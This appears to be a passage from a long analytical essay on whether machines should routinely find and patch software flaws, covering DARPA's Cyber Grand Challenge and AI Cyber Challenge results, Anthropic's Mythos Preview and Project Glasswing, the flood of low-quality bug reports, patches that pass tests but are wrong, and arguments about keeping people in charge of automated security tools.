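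The contest's programs, however, ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had stripped down for it. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as reading a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and DECREE had seven. Its programs could send and receive data, wait for it, obtain and release memory, get random numbers and stop. They had no files, and no threads for doing several things at once. DARPA made DECREE incompatible with all other software partly for safety. DECREE also spared the teams years of describing a real operating system to their tools, and many members of Team Shellphish thought it did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

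The programs were far smaller than a browser or a word processor. The contest also accepted only two kinds of exploit, which limited the flaws worth looking for. Mechanical Phish, for instance, could exploit four types of crash. A flaw that let a stranger approve a payment without causing a crash or a memory leak would have earned no points.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest with DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, held in the desert. They write that their prototypes would struggle with real software as much as those cars would have in a city. The comparison fits patching better than finding flaws, since Mayhem had already found thousands of bugs in Debian. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later patched other small programs successfully, but they advise against using their method on large ones. It can mistake an ordinary number for a memory address, and they doubt that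 anyone can fully rule out such errors.

The security firm Trail of Bits tried to use its system, Cyberdyne, on real software. Cyberdyne had not reached the final as an entrant, but it helped Deep Red's Rubeus find bugs. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) explain in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* that the firm adapted Linux programs to DECREE instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux. Engineers had to write stand-ins for the missing functions and small programs to exercise each feature under test. They did this by hand and needed the source code, which tools for binaries are meant to work without.

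In August 2016 Cyberdyne examined zlib, a very widely used compression library, for a fund run by Mozilla. Goodman and Dinaburg believe this was the first paid automatic security audit. It cost thousands of dollars less than a human audit and found no memory-safety flaws, so they concluded that the code they had assessed was very unlikely to contain any. That conclusion is reasonable for the code that builds zlib's decoding tables, where Cyberdyne ran 98 percent of the lines, but weaker for the main compression file, where it ran only 44 percent.

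## Should machines find and patch flaws as a matter of routine?

Cyberdyne's audit of zlib was one paid job on one library. Brumley wanted machines to check everything, and he made the case for it piecemeal, in the essay, an article and interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People can't check all the software that others release. The essay blames the shortage of white hats. In his 2018 article, Brumley adds that a new app reaches the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds.
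2. Machines can find flaws and prove them cheaply. The 2018 article supports this with the Debian study and its 28 cents a bug.
3. Machines working on that scale will find flaws before attackers do. Brumley said this in an interview with The Cipher Brief.
4. Every program should therefore pass an automatic check, which the 2018 article calls a "safety checkpoint".
5. In the distant future, machines will do the whole job alone. This is the essay's closing forecast.

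Brumley's argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5. The first four steps concern finding flaws, but the fifth also requires machine-made patches to be correct and somebody to install them.

His forecasts have varied. In 2015 he told Defense One, in *Where the Military's Smartest Hackers Aren't Human at All*, that he doubted full automation would replace people within ten years, since chess programs had needed a decade to compete with the best players. He also said that defence would always need a person to think up the next attack, which the essay's forecast contradicts. In June 2019, on a podcast that ForAllSecure transcribed as *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), he expected "a self-defending computer system" to be on sale in 10 to 15 years, between 2029 and 2034. The ten years from 2015 have now passed, and full automation has not replaced people, as he expected.

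### Finding flaws in real software

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested step 2 on software that people use. It ended in August 2025, when seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects such as curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Unlike Mayhem, which worked from binaries, these systems had the source code. They also had ready-made harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs into a chosen part of a project.

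DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the contest's official results. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) use the contest's database and the teams' code, and they count more real flaws (ones nobody had planted) than DARPA reported.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (63) | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws, by DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
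| Real flaws, by Zhang and colleagues' count | 25 | 12 |

The 68 percent is a share of all 63 planted flaws, not of the flaws the systems found, as DARPA describes it. The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 they found. DARPA at first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so early press reports have lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The results for real flaws were less encouraging for anyone who runs older software. According to the news site CyberScoop, the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, the language behind many of the memory errors that Mayhem looked for.

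DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 a task, counting any scoring success as a task, even a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, enough for some 2,360 successes at that price, which is many times the number of distinct flaws. A more useful figure is the roughly $3,000 that the winner, Team Atlanta, spent for each flaw it both proved and repaired. It spent about $103,000, based on the usage that Zhang and colleagues report, and correctly paired a proof with a working patch 34 times.

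This is about ten thousand times the Debian price, though 28 cents bought only a crash, in whichever program happened to have one. It is still cheap compared with skilled people. Brumley's example is a hacker called Loki, who earned $145,000 in 2016 for three browser exploits. So step 2 still holds, but a useful result costs thousands of dollars.

Language models have changed how machines search for flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing caught 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models. A model can read the code that opens a spreadsheet, work out what a valid file looks like, and write a short script that produces a dangerous one. Mayhem used its symbolic executor to get past a program's input checks. Of the seven finalists,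 only Team Atlanta used a related technique. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were easier to locate because they lay in recent changes to the code. The models failed on inputs that had to survive encryption, because they kept getting the calculations wrong.

Breakdowns affected the result, as they had in 2016. The systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think a system applying basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Some failures were mundane, such as Wireshark's 47 harnesses filling a disk. A machine that checks the world's software would face such problems every day, and nobody would have prepared the projects for it first.

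By 2026 a general-purpose model had provided the strongest evidence that machines can find serious flaws in important software, enough to settle any remaining doubts. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited number of companies instead of the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with freelance hackers, Anthropic counted 271 findings from the model in Firefox alone.

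### More flaws than fixes

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing. The counts for 22 May 2026 are Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and in a reposted news report.

| | All flaws | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
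| Possible flaws the model flagged | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Flaws Anthropic disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Flaws maintainers patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of what they received, and 14 percent of the serious flaws. The rates were low partly because Anthropic had announced the model only about six weeks earlier, and it explains that, by industry convention, a finder normally waits 90 days before making a flaw public. But some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Anthropic says the bottleneck is "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches".

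In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. His objection is fair for the top row of the table, since outsiders can't tell how many of the 23,019 flaws are real. The bottom row is more reliable because maintainers thought those flaws worth fixing.

Even before language models, Debian's maintainers had fixed only a small share of the bugs Mayhem found, but the volume of bugs grew in 2026. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to rank flaws and coordinate repairs across government and critical infrastructure. On 2 November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a social media comment that 3 percent of all the critical bugs ever recorded had turned up in the previous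 month. He agreed with the comment's general point, writing "It is a new world out there," but gave no source for the figure.

False reports add to the load. Brumley, now Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, wrote in an April 2026 post for the company that its queue of reports awaiting review had grown by 334 percent in three weeks, almost entirely from poor submissions. He uses the word "sloptimism" for the habit of sending in a plausible report written by a language model and hoping that it is true. None of the 20 reports that the maintainer of curl received in early 2026 described an actual vulnerability. Writing a convincing report used to require understanding the code. It now takes almost no effort, but checking one takes as long as ever.

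Brumley's main remedy is that people should ignore any report that lacks a reproducible proof. This was Mayhem's principle from the start, and it works well against false reports. But a volunteer with fifty proven flaws still has to write fifty patches, unless a machine writes them.

### Patches that pass every test

A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI patching tools the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and had people review every patch that passed all the automatic checks. The reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, a general coding tool, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler tool built for security work.

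Some of these patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. One made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges, and another introduced a memory leak. The projects' own tests missed all of these problems, and Mayhem's regression tests can miss such problems too.

Both tools ran on a model from February 2025, so the error rates would probably be lower with models from late 2026. The time people spend checking may be harder to reduce. The whole experiment cost about $341 in model fees, but the human review took two person-weeks.

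The contest systems did better on the whole, though unevenly. Reviewers accepted 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits's, but only 32 percent of Theori's, though Theori still came third. They accepted all of the patches from Shellphish, which filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. The more accurate systems generally tested a patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the result or had a model criticise it. Even at 84 percent, about one patch in six is wrong. That rate, though tolerable if a maintainer reads each patch, would be alarming if a machine installed them overnight on a hospital's computers.

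Somebody then has to install the patch, and warships at sea get no software updates until they return. On the 2019 podcast Brumley said that many programs aren't "testable". He said that when he asked companies how they tested a program they wanted him to protect, they told him they put it on a vehicle and flew the vehicle. He turned such customers away. He found that the firms most able to adopt his technology were modern software companies that often had the best security already.

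Customers could patch other companies' products themselves, without waiting for the vendor. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron expect this to improve security, but they ask who would be liable for a bad patch and whether customers have a right to repair the product. A worm that spread patches from device to device would be even faster, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2016 that it might break US computer crime law.

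### What attackers can do with the same tools

EFF published that warning on the day of the Cyber Grand Challenge final. It called the contest "very cool" and thought automatic patching might even the odds for defenders, but it worried about a worm that discovers new zero-days as it spreads. Many connected devices can't accept an update. Their obscurity had protected them until then, because breaking into an unpopular thermostat took a skilled person days or weeks for little gain. A machine that did the work would remove that protection from whole classes of devices at once.

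EFF asked researchers to match their precautions to the risk, but it didn't ask for a ban. If necessary, researchers would work only on computers with no network connection. EFF also asked them to consider what would happen if their code leaked, and proposed a conference like the one at Asilomar in 1975, where geneticists discussed the safety of their experiments. In 2016 it thought strict precautions were unnecessary because the contest machines could attack only DECREE, but it asked what would happen if later rounds used ordinary software.

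DARPA's next contest used ordinary software, and DARPA arranged for every finalist to release its system as open source. The release was less reckless because those systems prove a flaw mainly by triggering a crash, which falls far short of taking over a computer. Anthropic instead restricted Mythos Preview. In response, Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a company's internal judgement should not alone govern a technology this powerful.

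Brumley answered worries about misuse by pointing to scale. He told The Cipher Brief that ten people can examine ten programs, while machines could examine hundreds in the same time and find the flaws first. A new wireless router is "probably vulnerable", he said, and escapes attack only because nobody has got round to it. EFF's thermostat example relies on the same facts. Those facts give the advantage to whoever acts on a discovery faster. Because an attacker needs one working exploit but a defender has to get the patch onto every router, step 3 of the argument holds only where patches reach devices quickly.

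In the same interview he recommended that defenders save the exploits attackers use on them and deploy them "at a time and place of your choosing". An exploit works only while the flaw remains unpatched, so this advice is hard to reconcile with a plan to find and fix flaws. He conceded that an autonomous system could very quickly strike back at the wrong party. Matt Devost, a security executive whom The Cipher Brief also interviewed, imagined ransomware that picks its own victims and collects the money, and thought attackers might automate before defenders do.

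Schneier's changing predictions show how hard it is to judge whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, he predicted that it would help defenders more. He reasoned that they were losing because slow and easily bored people had to do so much of the work, and that AI would relieve them. By October 2025, he, Adkins and Evron feared that AI could shift the balance completely towards attackers. (They overstate one piece of evidence, calling the 54 planted flaws of the AI Cyber Challenge "new vulnerabilities".) In April 2026, he and Barath Raghavan predicted that AI would favour "the defense eventually, probably", after what might be a few years of constant hacks. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, also separates systems that are easy to patch, such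 as phones and browsers, from cars, fridges and electrical transformers, a distinction that explains more than any overall verdict for attack or defence. For the second group they recommend restrictive firewalls, since no patch may ever arrive.

### Mayhem and the hackers

Mayhem's commercial history has not followed the essay's forecast. After the 2016 contest, Brumley recalled on the podcast, the company spent about eight months "wandering in the wind" before a Pentagon innovation office asked it to adapt the technology to real operating systems. The $45 million contract followed in 2020. By then the US Army, Navy, Air Force and the internet company Cloudflare were using Mayhem, according to SoS-VO. The product had found a flaw in a commercial airliner's control software within minutes, and the manufacturer fixed it. But Mayhem worked only on Linux programs.

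ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and Bugcrowd bought it in November 2025. CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reports that the company had raised at least $36 million and that all 11 employees joined Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd pays people to find flaws, and Brumley's machine is now used alongside them. Ten years before the sale, he had doubted that machines would replace such people within a decade.

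Brumley later argued for keeping people firmly in charge. After the sale he told Pandagle, in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, that the contest's lasting lesson was "Don't break stuff", and that testing a decision matters as much as making one. He wants a "human-on-the-loop", someone who supervises the machine and can step in. He also wants a person to approve critical actions and sign off on the finished task, which is much stricter. One of his reasons is accountability. Another is that some flaws can't be seen without knowing what a program is for. In his example, a shop creates a link for sending someone a gift. The code works as written, but if the recipient posts the link publicly, anyone can claim the gift. A machine looking for crashes passes the program as safe because it doesn't crash.

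Brumley was selling a machine in 2019 and now works for a company that also sells access to people, so his commercial interest has shifted along with his emphasis. The reasons for keeping people involved still hold regardless of his interest. A wrong patch can do more damage than the flaw, and wrong patches get through the same automatic tests that would justify leaving people out.

The case for letting machines patch flaws without human approval rests on speed. The AI Cyber Challenge systems took 45 minutes on average to deliver a patch. According to SecurityWeek's article, a machine needs twenty hours to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit, so a fix that waits a month for approval leaves users exposed for most of that month. And if human capacity is the bottleneck, as Anthropic believes, requiring a person to approve every patch would keep it in place.

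Neither case covers all software. The argument from speed is strong for a web service that its owner can fully test and restore within minutes, because a bad patch does little harm. The argument is weak for a program that can only be tested by flying the vehicle it runs on.
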